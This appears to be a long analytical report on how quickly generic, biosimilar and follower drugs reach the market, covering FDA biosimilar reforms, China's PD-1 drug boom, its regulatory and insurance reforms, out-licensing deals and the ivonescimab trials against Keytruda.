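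Generics launch faster if the FDA has designated them as copies of a drug with too little competition. To earn exclusivity, their makers must apply when the original has no listed patents or exclusivities left. Of 127 such generics approved between 2018 and 2022, 106 launched within 75 days of approval. FDA researchers attribute this speed to a rule that makers lose their exclusivity if they miss that deadline, but the absence of patents may also have contributed.

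Approved biosimilars can also wait to launch. By the end of 2024 the FDA had approved 63, of which 13 had not launched, according to Eastern Research Group's *U.S. Biosimilar Market Entry Challenges and Facilitating Factors* (2025). In some cases a settlement sets the launch date. The FDA approved Celltrion's Eydenzelt, a biosimilar of the eye drug Eylea, in October 2025, but its agreed entry date is 31 December 2026, more than 14 months later, according to Fish & Richardson's *Biologics and Biosimilars Landscape 2025*.

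Settlement is the usual outcome of these disputes. *Accelerating biosimilar market access* covers 32 biosimilars that reached the market after litigation between 2010 and 2022. Their makers settled in 24 cases, won in five and lost in three. The median launch came 3.2 years after the original's primary patent expired when makers settled, and 2.3 years after when they won. The delay even among winners suggests that secondary patents, the litigation itself or unfinished development also held them back.

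### Manufacturing know-how and the FDA's easier rules

Biosimilar makers also rely on the originator's evidence, yet they spend at least ten times as much as generic makers. Eastern Research Group attributes much of the difference to the fairly large clinical studies that biosimilar makers often still have to run. Manufacturing accounts for another part. A patent or a laboratory analysis can reveal a protein's sequence, but the originator keeps its cell line and many details of its process secret. The copier has to develop its own process and adjust it until the product matches the original closely enough.

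Recent FDA proposals help separate the two barriers. In October 2025, the agency proposed dropping the comparative efficacy study for many biosimilars, according to HHS's *FDA Accelerates Biosimilar Development and Lowers Drug Costs* (2025). In these studies, patients receive either the biosimilar or the original drug, and researchers compare how well the two work. Developers would instead rely mainly on laboratory comparisons, together with a pharmacokinetic study, which tracks the drug's concentration in the body over time.

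RAPS's *FDA proposes to cut comparative efficacy study* explains that the efficacy study could still be necessary where blood levels are not very informative, for example because a drug acts only where it is applied. FDA commissioner Marty Makary also announced plans to end the special studies in which patients switch between the biosimilar and the original drug, which had been part of qualifying for interchangeable status.

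A second draft in March 2026 removed an earlier recommendation that developers run at least one pharmacokinetic study directly against the US-licensed version of the original, according to GaBI Online's *FDA updates draft biosimilar guidance, signalling greater flexibility for developers*. Goodwin's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance Further Streamlining Biosimilar Development* (2026) reports expected savings from avoiding an efficacy study, which takes one to three years and costs about $24 million, and says the changes to pharmacokinetic studies could save up to about $20 million more.

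Subtracting both amounts from the estimate of $100 million to $300 million leaves $56 million to $256 million, more than five times the highest figure for a generic. Development would still take four to eight years even if dropping the efficacy study shortened it by the study's full length. The remaining cost is only an upper limit on the cost of acquiring manufacturing know-how, because it also includes factories, laboratory comparisons and the remaining human studies, but it shows that trials account for only part of the gap between biosimilars and generics.

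Companies have responded to the proposals largely according to their interests. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Industry spars over FDA plan to cut comparative efficacy studies for biosimilars* that biosimilar makers welcomed the October plan but asked for clearer rules, while PhRMA, which represents originators, objected. The changes are too recent to have affected measured market life, since a biosimilar that began development after the October announcement would still be years from approval.

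The FDA's biosimilar plan may do more to increase the number of biologics that have a biosimilar than to speed the arrival of biosimilars of the best sellers. Bloomberg Government's *FDA’s Drug Price Push in Biosimilar Plan Hinges on Other Reforms* points out that overlapping patents and negotiated entry dates would remain. For less lucrative drugs, however, cost may be the main obstacle. Monge and Thai report that every biosimilar now in development copies a product with annual sales above $1 billion, and that only 10% of the biologics losing patent protection in the coming decade have a biosimilar in development.

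### Drugs without legal protection

Almost every new drug goes on sale with patents, data exclusivity or both. Approval records show when the first copier entered, but that copier chose when to start work knowing roughly when it could sell. The records therefore cannot show how soon copies would arrive without these legal protections.

Unpatented drugs before 1984 show that removing patents is not enough if every copier has to repeat the clinical trials. Because regulation imposed that requirement, these drugs don't isolate the effect of patents on copying.

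*Time to Marketing of Generic Drugs After Patent Expiration in Canada* examines more recent data on 121 drugs whose patents had expired. Of these, 29 had a generic, which arrived an average of 1.5 years after expiry. The other 92, including all 25 biologics, had no copy. Some may have gained one later, but copying clearly does not follow expiry at once, and for small markets it may never happen.

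The 1.5 years also understates the time needed to make a copy, since generic makers could prepare before the expiry. A better estimate for a small molecule is the two to three years of development plus the time for FDA review. This estimate assumes that the copier may rely on the originator's trials. Without that right, a copier might need trials lasting closer to the nine years that follow-on drugs typically spend in human testing.

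The estimate also assumes that the originator would behave the same way with no prospect of legal protection. It might instead keep more of its chemistry secret, or not develop the drug at all.

### Prices and research after copies arrive

Generics quickly take most of the original's sales. Monge and Thai report that the first generic typically costs 40% less than the brand, and that the tenth costs 90% less. Generics have about 75% of the market after one year and 90% after three. Eglovitch reports that FDA researchers found a smaller average price reduction of 31%. The price estimates may be consistent, since discounts depend heavily on how many generics have entered.

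For most biologics, the originator's commercial advantage lasts well beyond the arrival of the first copy. Biosimilars usually enter at discounts of only 5% to 25%. They have at most 40% of the market after a year and an average of 52% after three years, ranging from under 15% to 80%. Their makers have more development cost to recover, and limits on substitution slow their uptake. But more competitors can push prices down sharply. When the tenth biosimilar of the arthritis drug Humira launched, three of the ten were selling at about 85% below the original's price.

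Cheap copies can also discourage research on new drugs for the same conditions, because a new drug must compete with them. Branstetter and colleagues estimated that a 10% relative rise in generics' share of a therapeutic market, such as from 50% to 55%, is associated with 7.9% fewer compounds entering early development in that market. For potential first-in-class drugs, the decline was 4.6%.

They combined American sales data with records of companies' early-stage projects, and compared fairly narrow therapeutic markets over time. They also adjusted for each company's research ability and for scientific opportunity, which they measured by counting medical journal articles, weighted by citations. Without the adjustment for scientific opportunity, a field in which science had stalled could be mistaken for one that generics had damaged.

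Several checks support their interpretation. The effect was too small to distinguish from zero in markets where doctors cannot easily replace branded drugs with generics. It was also much weaker for late-stage projects, which companies have more reason to finish. The main result held among companies in the same market and year, a comparison that removes anything that affected them all equally.

Generics did not enter markets at random, so something that affected some companies more than others could still bias the estimate. The total number of compounds in early development rose during the study period, so the result does not imply that research fell overall. Companies also shifted towards biologics, which then had no biosimilar competition in the United States. The study measured the market share of generics, not the years before they arrived, so its result does not show how much research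 would change if the imitation lag became a year shorter.

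## Trial registries, policy changes and China's fast-follower drug makers

Until the mid-2010s, Chinese drug companies mostly made generics. By early 2022, nine of them had won approval for their own versions of one of the best-selling new types of cancer drug, and China was starting more clinical trials than the United States. In the meantime, the Chinese government had shortened the wait for permission to begin trials and extended public insurance to expensive new drugs. Both reforms mattered more for some diseases than for others, and economists have used these differences to estimate what had held the companies back.

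### PD-1 drugs and their Chinese followers

T cells are immune cells that can kill cancer cells. They carry a receptor, PD-1, which restrains them when another protein, PD-L1, binds to it. This restraint normally protects healthy tissue, but many tumours produce large amounts of PD-L1 and so escape attack. An antibody that attaches to either protein prevents the two from binding, which removes the restraint. Analysts usually count antibodies against either protein as PD-1 drugs.

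The FDA approved its first PD-1 inhibitor, Merck's Keytruda (pembrolizumab), in September 2014, and Bristol-Myers Squibb's Opdivo (nivolumab) later that year. China's drug regulator approved the first Chinese-made one, Junshi's Tuoyi (toripalimab), on 17 December 2018, according to a table in Oncology Pipeline's *China's 20th PD-(L)1 drug*. That is a lag of 4.3 years behind Keytruda. Innovent's Tyvyt (sintilimab) followed a week after Tuoyi.

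The 4.3-year lag is measured from an American approval to a Chinese one. The lag was shorter within China and longer within the United States. *PD-1/PD-L1 Based Combinational Cancer Therapy* shows that Keytruda and Opdivo reached China only in 2018, so Tuoyi was less than a year behind them there. In June 2021, almost seven years after Keytruda's American approval, The Japan Times reported that no Chinese-made version had yet sold outside China.

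Even 4.3 years is short for a follow-on drug, since those the FDA approved in the early 2010s had spent almost nine years in trials. Junshi had probably begun work before Keytruda's approval, and it needed less evidence than a full approval requires. According to *Toripalimab*, the regulator approved Tuoyi conditionally, for advanced melanoma that had not responded to earlier treatment. Conditional approval lets a company sell a drug on early evidence while it completes further trials.

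Many others followed. In July 2017, *Ongoing clinical trials of PD-1 and PD-L1 inhibitors for lung cancer* (Liu and Wu, 2017) still described Chinese trials of these drugs as early-stage. Oncology Pipeline lists nine drugs from Chinese companies that had been approved by March 2022. The review *Overcoming resistance to anti-PD-1/PD-L1 therapy in cancer* later counted 32 PD-1 drugs approved worldwide, ten by the FDA, 19 by the Chinese regulator and three elsewhere. Since these add up to 32, the review seems to count each drug only once, so the 19 probably exclude Keytruda and other imports.

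Far more companies tried to develop PD-1 drugs in China than succeeded. *A multicenter, real‐world study on effectiveness and safety* reports that over 150 companies were involved in more than 657 registered trials of these drugs in China, 183 of them in phase III.

To reach most Chinese patients, a company needs its drug on the National Reimbursement Drug List, which determines what public insurance pays for. Innovent's Tyvyt was the first PD-1 drug on the list. Innovent cut the drug's price by 60% according to The Japan Times and by 64% according to ILCN's *China’s Domestic PD-1/PD-L1 Inhibitors Demanding Global Attention*. Junshi, BeiGene and Jiangsu Hengrui then cut the prices of their PD-1 drugs by about 80%, and those drugs joined the list in 2021. No foreign PD-1 drug was on it by mid-2021.

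Foreign drugs also cost much more than Chinese ones. *Availability and Affordability of Oncology Drugs* puts a year of Keytruda at about $173,000 in the United States and $96,000 in China. A year of treatment with each of seven Chinese-made drugs cost between $13,000 and $57,000.

### Why so many companies chose one target

Keytruda and Opdivo had shown that blocking PD-1 works, which removed much of the risk for followers. A company that picks an untested target can spend years on an antibody that behaves as designed but still fails to help patients. *The clinical trial landscape of bispecific antibodies in non-small cell lung cancer* offers this risk only as a plausible explanation for why Chinese trials concentrate on a few proven targets, because trial registries do not record why a company chose a target.

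The market was also unusually attractive. Analysts expected Merck's Keytruda alone to earn more than $17 billion in 2021. Caicun Zhou, a lung cancer specialist at Tongji University in Shanghai, told ILCN that ordinary Chinese people could not afford the foreign drugs. A Chinese company could therefore hope for large sales at home without a better drug than Keytruda.

This choice made sense for each company, but it led to a great deal of duplicated work. Every follower needed its own trials, and trials of near-identical drugs compete for the same patients and doctors. But the large number of rivals also helped bring prices down. Richard Pazdur, then the FDA's leading cancer official, said in 2016 that too many companies were pursuing the same approach. In 2019 he encouraged Chinese companies to bring their versions to the United States if they could sell them for less.

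China's regulator became less willing to approve similar drugs. It refused geptanolimab, another PD-1 antibody, mainly because the company had not shown a clear benefit and partly because several very similar drugs were already on the market. *Accelerating cancer therapy review*, which describes the decision, found that three quarters of the cancer drugs that Chinese companies developed between 2005 and 2021 were not innovative in either mechanism or therapy. The regulator also issued guidance on developing cancer drugs according to their clinical value, and it increasingly asks for evidence of benefit over the standard treatment.

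It is harder for a follower to improve on the standard treatment than to show that its drug works. But the regulator's stricter demands did not quickly end the boom. Of the 32 PD-1 drugs approved worldwide, 21 were approved in roughly the four years after the start of 2021. Most of those companies had presumably begun their trials before the demands changed.

### The approval queue and the 2015 reform

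Before a company can test a new drug in people, it needs the regulator's permission. In the United States, a company that files an investigational new drug (IND) application can go ahead if the FDA does not object within 30 days. In China, the average wait between 2011 and 2014 was about 500 days, according to *Improving Regulation for Innovation* (Jia, Ma and colleagues, 2023). In 2014 the Chinese regulator received 8,868 applications of all kinds and completed 5,261. Its backlog had reached 18,597, which would have taken three and a half years to clear at that pace, even with no new applications.

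Foreign companies waited in the same queue. In 2016, *A Mini-Review for Cancer Immunotherapy* reported that the regulator was still assessing most of the applications to test Opdivo and Keytruda in China. Some foreign companies waited years before applying. *Impact of China's Drug Regulatory Reforms on the Development of Anti-Tumor Drugs* notes that the leukaemia drug Blincyto won FDA approval in 2014, but its maker did not apply to sell it in China until 2019.

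The reform began in August 2015. The regulator charged applicants higher fees and used the money to hire reviewers, whose number rose from about 70 to about 800 by 2018. It also created a faster track for drugs with high clinical value, published clearer criteria and punished companies that falsified data. The average wait fell to under 100 days by 2021.

Applications rose as the wait fell, but the Chinese drug industry was growing anyway. Jia and colleagues therefore compared 109 categories of drugs, which together account for 93% of the IND applications from 2011 to 2021. The wait shortened by different amounts in different categories. If it had been discouraging companies, applications should have increased most where it shortened most. Their model is essentially:

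expected applications = exp(category effect + year effect + β × cut in waiting time)

The category effect absorbs lasting differences between categories, such as the greater popularity of cancer research, and the year effect absorbs anything that changed for all categories at once, such as national economic growth. β then measures the link between the cut in waiting time and the additional growth in applications, separately for different periods.

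For 2018 to 2021, β was 0.68 for each 227-day cut in the wait, an increase in applications of exp(0.68) − 1, or about 97%. Jia and colleagues describe it as a 68% increase, but reading β as a percentage is accurate only when β is small. With controls for differences between the categories before the reform, β was 0.51, an increase of about 67%.

Before 2015, applications grew no faster in the categories that later had the largest cuts in waiting time, which makes it less likely that these were simply the most promising fields. The cuts depended mainly on how long the wait had been, and Jia and colleagues attribute the long waits to a shortage of reviewers. The share of applications that led to a registered trial also rose, from 61% before the reform to 79% after it.

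Companies founded after the reform made 44% of the additional applications and contributed much more to novelty. Jia and colleagues counted a drug as novel if no drug registered in the United States had the same target. The share of Chinese applications aimed at targets already used in the United States fell from 86% in 2011 to 74% in 2021. Within a given category, however, faster approval did not lead established or new companies to choose noticeably newer targets.

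The reform instead changed who applied. In 2020, 80% of established companies' targets were already in use in the United States, compared with 67% of new companies' targets. As new companies filed more applications, the overall share of such targets fell. Jia and colleagues attribute 3.3 percentage points of the 9.2-point fall between 2015 and 2021 to the reform, and 2.6 of those 3.3 points to new companies. Even so, most of the boom consisted of follower drugs, since about three quarters of all applications in 2021 were for drugs aimed at known targets.

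The design has several weaknesses. The regulator introduced fees, penalties and priority reviews together, and Jia and colleagues do not try to separate their effects. If companies moved projects from a slow category to a fast one, the reform would look more effective than it was. The study also measures an early outcome. By the end of the study, only 15% of the drugs allowed into trials after the reform had reached the final application for sale.

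The most serious problem is the insurance reform of 2016. With controls, the effect of shorter waits was clear only from 2018, when the reform was also under way. Jia and colleagues found no significant correlation between the cut in a drug category's waiting time and the number of its drugs on the insurance list. But the number of drugs is a poor measure of how much each one could earn, and cancer drugs had both large cuts in waiting time and the largest increase in revenue.

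### The insurance reform of 2016

China's public insurance covers more than 95% of the population, but before 2016 it paid mainly for cheap generics. The government had not updated the reimbursement list since 2009, so patients paid the full price of any drug launched after that.

In 2016 the government began negotiating with companies that were the only seller of a drug. If they agree on a price, the drug goes on the list and public insurance pays part of the cost. The programme grew from three successful negotiations in the pilot round to 79 in 2022 (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025, *Expected Insurance Coverage and Pharmaceutical Innovation*). Companies can walk away, and a quarter of negotiations failed (Barwick, Swanson and Xia, 2026, *A Double Dose of Reform*).

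In *From Free Rider to Innovator*, the most detailed study of the reform's effect on research, Barwick, Xia and Xia (2026) report that when a drug joined the list, its price fell by 50% to 60% on average, the quantity sold rose by 350% and revenue doubled. For cancer drugs, they report a 500% increase in revenue. *China Is Now a Global Drug Innovation Powerhouse*, a brief on the study from SCCEI at Stanford University, gives averages for these drugs that are hard to reconcile with that figure. A 66% price cut and a nearly tenfold rise in quantity would only slightly more than triple a drug's revenue. Averages across drugs need not multiply exactly, but the 500% is best treated as a rough figure.

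Barwick and colleagues began by comparing the number of clinical trials in China and the United States, using a commercial database. The two numbers moved in parallel until 2016, when China's began to climb much faster. By 2024 it had risen by 172% relative to the American number. Domestic companies accounted for 88% of the increase in private-sector trials after 2015. The totals depend on the database. Their database shows more than 5,000 Chinese trials in 2024, while Yicai Global's *China’s Clinical Trial Registrations Surpass 5,000 for First Time in 2025* dates that milestone to 2025.

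High-novelty trials in China increased by 49% to 123% relative to the United States, depending on which of three definitions is used. The first counts trials of drugs that score above the median for how new their mechanism is. The second counts trials that a language model identified as testing new molecules. The third counts phase III trials that compare a drug with a patented drug instead of a placebo or an old medicine. All three increases were smaller than the 172% increase for trials overall, so novel trials did not become a larger share of China's total relative to the United States.

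The timing alone cannot show that insurance caused the increase, because much else changed in China around 2016. Barwick and colleagues therefore compared 332 disease categories. Trials increased most for diseases in which many drugs joined the reimbursement list, such as lung, liver and kidney cancer, and did not increase after 2015 in categories where no drug joined. This difference between diseases rules out a purely national cause, such as general economic growth.

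They then estimated how much each factor contributed to the growth in cancer trials. According to SCCEI, China started 1,004 more cancer trials in 2024 than in 2016, and the insurance reform accounts for 439 of them, or about 43%. Growth in scientific knowledge, measured by publications, and the return of Chinese scientists trained in the United States together account for 24%. In a July 2026 column, Barwick and colleagues attribute another 19% to venture capital, which leaves about an eighth of the growth unexplained.

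A disease could also have many drugs on the list because companies were already developing drugs for it, and that earlier work could have led to both the insurance coverage and the trials. Barwick and colleagues adjusted for lasting differences between diseases and for changes in how many people had each disease. These adjustments address differences in demand, but a scientific advance that made one cancer easier to treat could still have increased both trials and coverage.

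The economist Florian Ederer raised other objections in a conference discussion of the study, *Discussion of "From Free Rider to Innovator"* (Ederer, 2026). He called the study a "big, careful, and important paper" but noted that the insurance reform coincided with other reforms and with geopolitical shifts. He pointed out that the novelty measures rely on incomplete data about drug mechanisms and on a language model whose accuracy needs testing. He also asked for margins of error on the decomposition and a fuller discussion of its assumption that the effects of the different causes simply add together.

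That assumption matters because some of the causes probably depend on one another. Suppose a company will start a trial only if the wait is short and it expects large sales. Neither a shorter wait nor insurance coverage alone would lead to a trial, but both together would, so there would be no correct way to divide the credit between them. Similarly, venture capitalists may have invested in Chinese drug companies because they expected insurance to pay for the drugs.

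Liu and colleagues separated the two reforms in another way, by comparing trials of new drugs with trials of preventive vaccines, which by law Chinese public insurance does not cover. Vaccine makers faced the same regulator and the same approval reform, so a difference that emerged after 2016 is more likely to come from insurance. The insurance reform added 0.56 trials per disease per year, compared with an average of 0.18 before it. The increase came mainly from more innovative drugs. Vaccines are an imperfect comparison, however, because the study runs to 2023 and so includes the pandemic, which affected vaccine research more than most other fields.

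### How much the shorter queue mattered

Barwick and colleagues attribute much less to the approval reform than Jia and colleagues do. Two versions of the Barwick results have circulated, and they seem to conflict. In one, clearing the backlog raised the number of trials by 8%. In the other, the approval reform, China's adoption of international regulatory standards and the industrial policy Made in China 2025 together account for less than 1% of the growth in cancer trials.

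The July 2026 column by Barwick and colleagues gives both figures. The 8% is an increase in the number of trials, while the figure of less than 1% is a share of the growth in cancer trials between 2016 and 2024. Trials in China grew so much that even a noticeable increase is a small share of the growth. An 8% increase is only about a twentieth of a 172% increase from the same starting level. The cancer share may be smaller still because it is calculated from 2016, after the approval reform had started, and so leaves out any effect the reform had before then. The 8% is therefore the better estimate of the effect of faster approval on the number of trials.

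It is still far below the increase of 67% or more that Jia and colleagues found for each 227-day cut. The two studies count different things, since a drug needs only one permission to begin testing but may go through many trials. Jia and colleagues may also overstate the effect of shorter waits, because their main model leaves out insurance. Barwick and colleagues may understate it, because they measure insurance by the number of drugs on the list. A drug can join the list only after the regulator approves it, so some of the effect they attribute to insurance may have depended on faster approval. The true effect of the shorter queue probably lies between the two estimates.

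Both studies nevertheless imply that the speed of Chinese followers depended on approval queues and expected sales as well as on knowledge. The PD-1 drugs are consistent with this. By the end of 2014, drug companies worldwide knew that blocking PD-1 worked. A Chinese company still had to make and test its own antibody, but the average 500-day wait for permission to begin trials was equal to almost a third of the 4.3 years between Keytruda and Tuoyi. With a 100-day wait, a typical follower could have started its trials more than a year earlier.

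Expected sales probably affected how many companies followed more than they affected when the first one arrived. The government announced the results of its first price negotiations in May 2016, and a drug approved in December 2018 must have been in development before then. Companies that joined later could see that Tyvyt had gained public insurance coverage and that this had required a price cut of at least 60%.

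## Licensing deals and head-to-head trials as evidence that followers caught up

In the 2010s, Chinese drug companies followed American ones in developing PD-1 drugs, which free immune cells to attack tumours. By 2025, foreign companies were signing well over a hundred deals a year for the rights to Chinese drugs, and one Chinese drug had beaten Keytruda in a head-to-head trial. The trial is stronger evidence of catching up than the deals, which reflect only what buyers hope the drugs will do.

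### How a licensing deal is built

In an out-licensing deal, a company sells another company the right to develop and market its drug, usually in certain countries. The buyer pays an upfront fee on signing and promises milestone payments if, for example, the drug enters a late-stage trial, wins approval or reaches a sales target. It usually also pays royalties, a share of sales. The headline value is the upfront fee plus every possible milestone payment, and normally excludes royalties.

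Suppose a buyer pays $50 million upfront and promises $150 million on approval and $800 million if sales reach set targets. The headline value is $1 billion. If the drug has a 10% chance of approval, and an approved drug has a 25% chance of reaching the sales targets, the seller's expected payment is $50 million + $15 million + $20 million = $85 million before royalties.

Real deals show similar gaps between announced and paid value. Valencia, in *China's Out-Licensing Deals Bear Fruit in 2025*, describes a cancer drug licensed in 2023 for up to $8.4 billion. The developer received $800 million upfront and a $250 million milestone payment in November 2025, together an eighth of the announced value. Other deals end early. The Chinese company ImmuneOnco took back two antibodies from its partner Axion Bio and kept $35 million from a deal announced at more than $2 billion, according to Caixin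 Global's *Chinese Drugmakers Strike Record $136 Billion in Cross-Border Licensing Deals* (2026).

### Deal totals for 2025 and 2026

The data company PharmCube counted 157 out-licensing deals by Chinese drug companies in 2025, worth up to $135.7 billion, up from 94 deals worth up to $51.9 billion in 2024. Upfront payments in 2025 were $7.0 billion, about 5% of the maximum value. The average deal was worth up to $864 million but brought in about $45 million on signing. A few very large deals also make up much of the total. The largest that Caixin Global lists, at more than $13 billion, accounts for almost a tenth of it.

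Another count for 2025 lists 186 deals worth $137.7 billion. That is 29 more deals than PharmCube counted but only $2 billion more in value, so if the second count includes all of PharmCube's deals, the extra ones average about $70 million. The extra deals are probably small, have undisclosed terms, or fall outside PharmCube's criteria, which exclude vaccines, biosimilars, generics, traditional medicines, improved versions of existing drugs, and companies from Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan.

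The total grew faster still in early 2026. Chinese companies signed deals worth nearly $110 billion in the first half of the year, according to Wu (2026), in *China's Outbound Licensing of Novel Drugs in First Half*. The latest figure is about $130 billion for the first three quarters, according to the Xinhua reporter 戴 (2026), in *对外授权日益活跃，中国创新药价值获全球重估*. The two figures imply only about $20 billion for the third quarter, down from an average of about $55 billion in the first two. Deals vary so much in size that one slow quarter is weak evidence about the trend.

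Upfront payments are a better guide than headline totals because the buyer has already spent the money. Xinhua's *China's innovative drugs gain wider global reach, signaling growing recognition* (2026) reports that upfront payments had passed $10 billion by mid-September, about 8% of a headline total of more than $120 billion. That was already more than the upfront payments for all of 2025.

Very little licensing now goes the other way, from foreign companies to Chinese ones. Chinese companies' purchases of foreign drug rights should have a potential value of just over $2 billion in 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese Drugmakers' Potential In-Licensing Deals to Likely Double to Over USD2 Billion*. Comparing deal values somewhat exaggerates the imbalance, because a Chinese buyer typically acquires rights only for China, while a Western buyer acquires them for richer markets.

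### Ivonescimab and the trial against Keytruda

Ivonescimab, which the Chinese company Akeso invented, blocks PD-1, as Keytruda does, but also blocks VEGF, a protein that stimulates the growth of the blood vessels that feed a tumour. It is a bispecific antibody, meaning that one molecule binds two targets. Drugs against each target already existed, but Akeso's was the first to combine them in one antibody. A strict classification would therefore make ivonescimab the first drug in a new class instead of a late entrant in Keytruda's.

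In 2022 the American company Summit Therapeutics licensed the drug for up to $5 billion. The license covered the United States, Canada, Europe and Japan, according to MarketWatch's *FDA declined to approve one of biotech's most closely watched cancer drugs* (2026), while Akeso kept the rights in China.

Akeso then compared ivonescimab directly with Keytruda in a trial called HARMONi-2. Between November 2022 and August 2023, 398 patients at Chinese hospitals joined the trial and were randomly assigned to one of the two drugs. All had previously untreated advanced lung cancer and tumours that produced PD-L1, the protein that activates PD-1.

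The trial first measured progression-free survival, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies. The median was 11.1 months with ivonescimab and 5.8 months with Keytruda. Based on these results, China approved ivonescimab for such patients in April 2025. It had already approved the drug for another group in May 2024.

Overall survival matters more than delayed tumour growth, because a drug that delays growth does not always lengthen life. The ASCO Post's *Ivonescimab Significantly Improves Overall Survival vs Pembrolizumab in PD-L1–Positive Advanced NSCLC* (2026) reports median survival of 30.8 months with ivonescimab and 22.6 months with Keytruda. The hazard ratio was 0.73, meaning that patients on ivonescimab died at a rate about 27% lower. The advantage was clear in patients whose tumours produced a lot of PD-L1, but in those with lower levels it was small enough to be due to chance.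 Treatment caused serious side effects in 29.9% of patients on ivonescimab and 21.6% of those on Keytruda.

In a second trial, HARMONi-6, ivonescimab also outperformed tislelizumab, the PD-1 drug from the Chinese company BeiGene. According to CURE's *Ivonescimab Extends Survival in Advanced Squamous Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer* (2026), median survival was 27.9 months with ivonescimab plus chemotherapy and 23.7 months with tislelizumab plus chemotherapy. A Chinese drug had thus outperformed both the American drug and one of its Chinese followers.

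### The global trials and the American refusal

Summit based its first American application on a different trial, HARMONi, which enrolled patients in China and abroad. Their lung cancer had a mutation in the EGFR gene and had progressed despite treatment with a drug aimed at that mutation. Everyone received chemotherapy, with either ivonescimab or a placebo. The trial tested whether ivonescimab adds anything to chemotherapy, so it doesn't show how the drug compares with Keytruda.

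EconoTimes' *Summit Says FDA Rejected Ivonescimab Application Over Survival Evidence* (2026) reports that ivonescimab extended median progression-free survival from 4.4 to 6.8 months. Median overall survival was 16.8 months with ivonescimab and 14.0 without it, but the p-value was 0.057, just above the usual limit of 0.05. A drug with no effect on survival would produce a difference at least this large about 6% of the time.

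Summit announced on 15 November 2026 that the FDA had refused to approve its cancer drug. The agency concluded that slower tumour growth did not justify approval without a statistically significant gain in survival. It had warned Summit before the company applied that this evidence was not enough, according to Bloomberg Law's *Summit Seeks Cancer Drug's Approval Despite US Regulator Warning* (2025).

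Summit's later analysis, with data up to June 2026, gave a p-value of 0.015. But Summit ran it after missing the planned target, and repeated analyses of the same trial will sometimes produce a good result by luck. The oncologist Leighl (2026), in *Dr Leighl on HARMONi Survival Data and the FDA's Decision on Ivonescimab*, thinks the survival difference is real and considers the longer follow-up stronger evidence. The estimated effect hardly changed between the two analyses, with hazard ratios of 0.79 and 0.76, so the drug probably does lengthen life in these patients, though the trial could not provide the certainty the FDA wanted.

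Running the trial abroad was part of the difficulty. Yicai Global's *China's Akeso Sinks After US FDA Rejects License Application* reports that Akeso's chairwoman, Michelle Xia, said enrolment outside China began later and went slowly because doctors and patients there did not know the drug. The results were also less impressive in international patients than in Chinese ones, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA starts review of Summit's VEGFxPD-1 bispecific*. This raised the possibility that the drug's victory over Keytruda would not hold outside China.

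Two weeks after the refusal, Summit announced results that make this less likely. HARMONi-3 is a global, double-blind trial of ivonescimab against Keytruda, each with chemotherapy, as the first treatment for advanced lung cancer. OncLive's *Ivonescimab Plus Chemo Meets PFS End Point in First-Line Squamous NSCLC* (2026) reports that among the 603 patients with the squamous type, median progression-free survival was 4.0 months longer with ivonescimab, and the risk of progression or death was 30% lower. The benefit was consistent in Asian and Western patients.

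The trial has not yet shown that these patients live longer. An early survival analysis favoured ivonescimab, but follow-up continues, and results for about 1,000 patients with non-squamous cancer are pending. As of early December 2026, the FDA had not approved ivonescimab for any use. Summit plans to discuss the new results with the agency, which has just refused to approve the drug for a different group of patients because a survival benefit had not been proven in them.

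### Who is first with a new kind of cancer drug

American regulators still approve far more of the first drugs in new classes. Eglovitch reports a comparison of cancer drug approvals from 2020 to 2025, which the research organisation Friends of Cancer Research published in *Health Affairs*.

| Cancer drugs approved, 2020–2025 | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| All | 87 | 94 |
| First in their class worldwide | 30 | 6 |
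| Share that were first in class | 34% | 6% |
| First-in-class drugs later approved by the other country | 13 | 0 |

The table compares regulators, not inventors. A company may choose to launch a drug first in the United States, where prices are high, even if it discovered the drug elsewhere. Foreign drugs can also reach China first. In 2026 China became the first country to approve asundexian, a pill from the German company Bayer that reduces the risk of another stroke, although Bayer had applied in the United States and the European Union at the same time.

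Approvals also reflect decisions made years earlier. First-in-class drugs typically spend almost ten years in clinical trials, so many of those approved between 2020 and 2025 began testing when Chinese companies still mostly made generics. More recent approvals suggest that the gap is closing. Wu reports that China approved 11 first-in-class drugs across all diseases in the first half of 2026, all developed in China. It also approved 11 in the whole of 2025, but only four of those were developed in China. These numbers are small and depend on the Chinese regulator's judgement of what counts as first in class.

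The American lead in first-in-class drugs is compatible with ivonescimab's success, because a company can improve on a proven idea without being the first to prove one. According to Caixin Global, most of the drugs that Chinese companies license abroad are attempts to be the best in an existing class.

### Quality, low cost or expiring patents

Foreign companies might buy Chinese drugs because the drugs are good, because they are cheap, or because the buyers urgently need something to sell. Caixin Global stresses the last reason, since many large companies have best-selling drugs whose patents will soon expire. Expiring patents explain why these companies are buying now, but not why they buy so much from China when small American and European companies also have drugs to sell.

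Low cost better explains that choice. The *Health Affairs* study attributes China's growing output partly to faster and cheaper clinical trials. Such trials let a company test more molecules and offer buyers early human results instead of laboratory data. *Trump can strengthen US biotech by getting restrictions right* (Gerrish, 2026) reports that Chinese companies originated nearly half of the new molecules that entered human trials in the first half of 2025, compared with 17% a decade earlier. At that share, they would sign many deals even if their drugs were only average. But matching the average quality of the world's drug candidates would still be a large advance for an industry that recently made generics.

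The prices paid to license drugs similar to ivonescimab are harder to explain by low cost alone. In May 2025 Pfizer paid the Chinese company 3SBio $1.25 billion upfront for another antibody against PD-1 and VEGF, with up to $4.8 billion in milestones. The upfront fee was about a fifth of the deal's total potential value, four times the average share for that year. Merck, which makes Keytruda, licensed a third such antibody from China and paid a $300 million milestone for it in July 2025. Merck needs new products because Keytruda will lose patent protection, but any promising cancer drug could have met that need. These two payments suggest that companies with expert knowledge of the field expected the Chinese improvement to work.

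### American and Chinese restrictions

On 22 October 2026 the US Treasury proposed rules that would restrict American investment in Chinese biotechnology. The rules would implement the COINS Act of 2025, which limits investment in sensitive Chinese technologies such as semiconductors and AI. According to Gerrish, a former American trade official, the rules would stop American companies from buying stakes in private Chinese biotechnology companies or forming joint ventures with them to develop drugs.

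Liu (2026) reports in *Treasury sweeps biotech into proposed COINS Act restrictions* that ordinary licensing deals would remain legal under the proposal. Barrie (2026) reports in *US targets Chinese biotech investment, but licensing deals remain exempt* that the proposal would affect "NewCo" deals, in which investors set up a new company outside China to develop the drug and the Chinese developer receives shares in it. Valencia counts nine of these in 2025, about 6% of all deals, so the direct effect on licensing would be small. Industry insiders quoted in Yicai Global's *Chinese Drug Licensing Boom Seen Intact* also expect ordinary licensing to continue.

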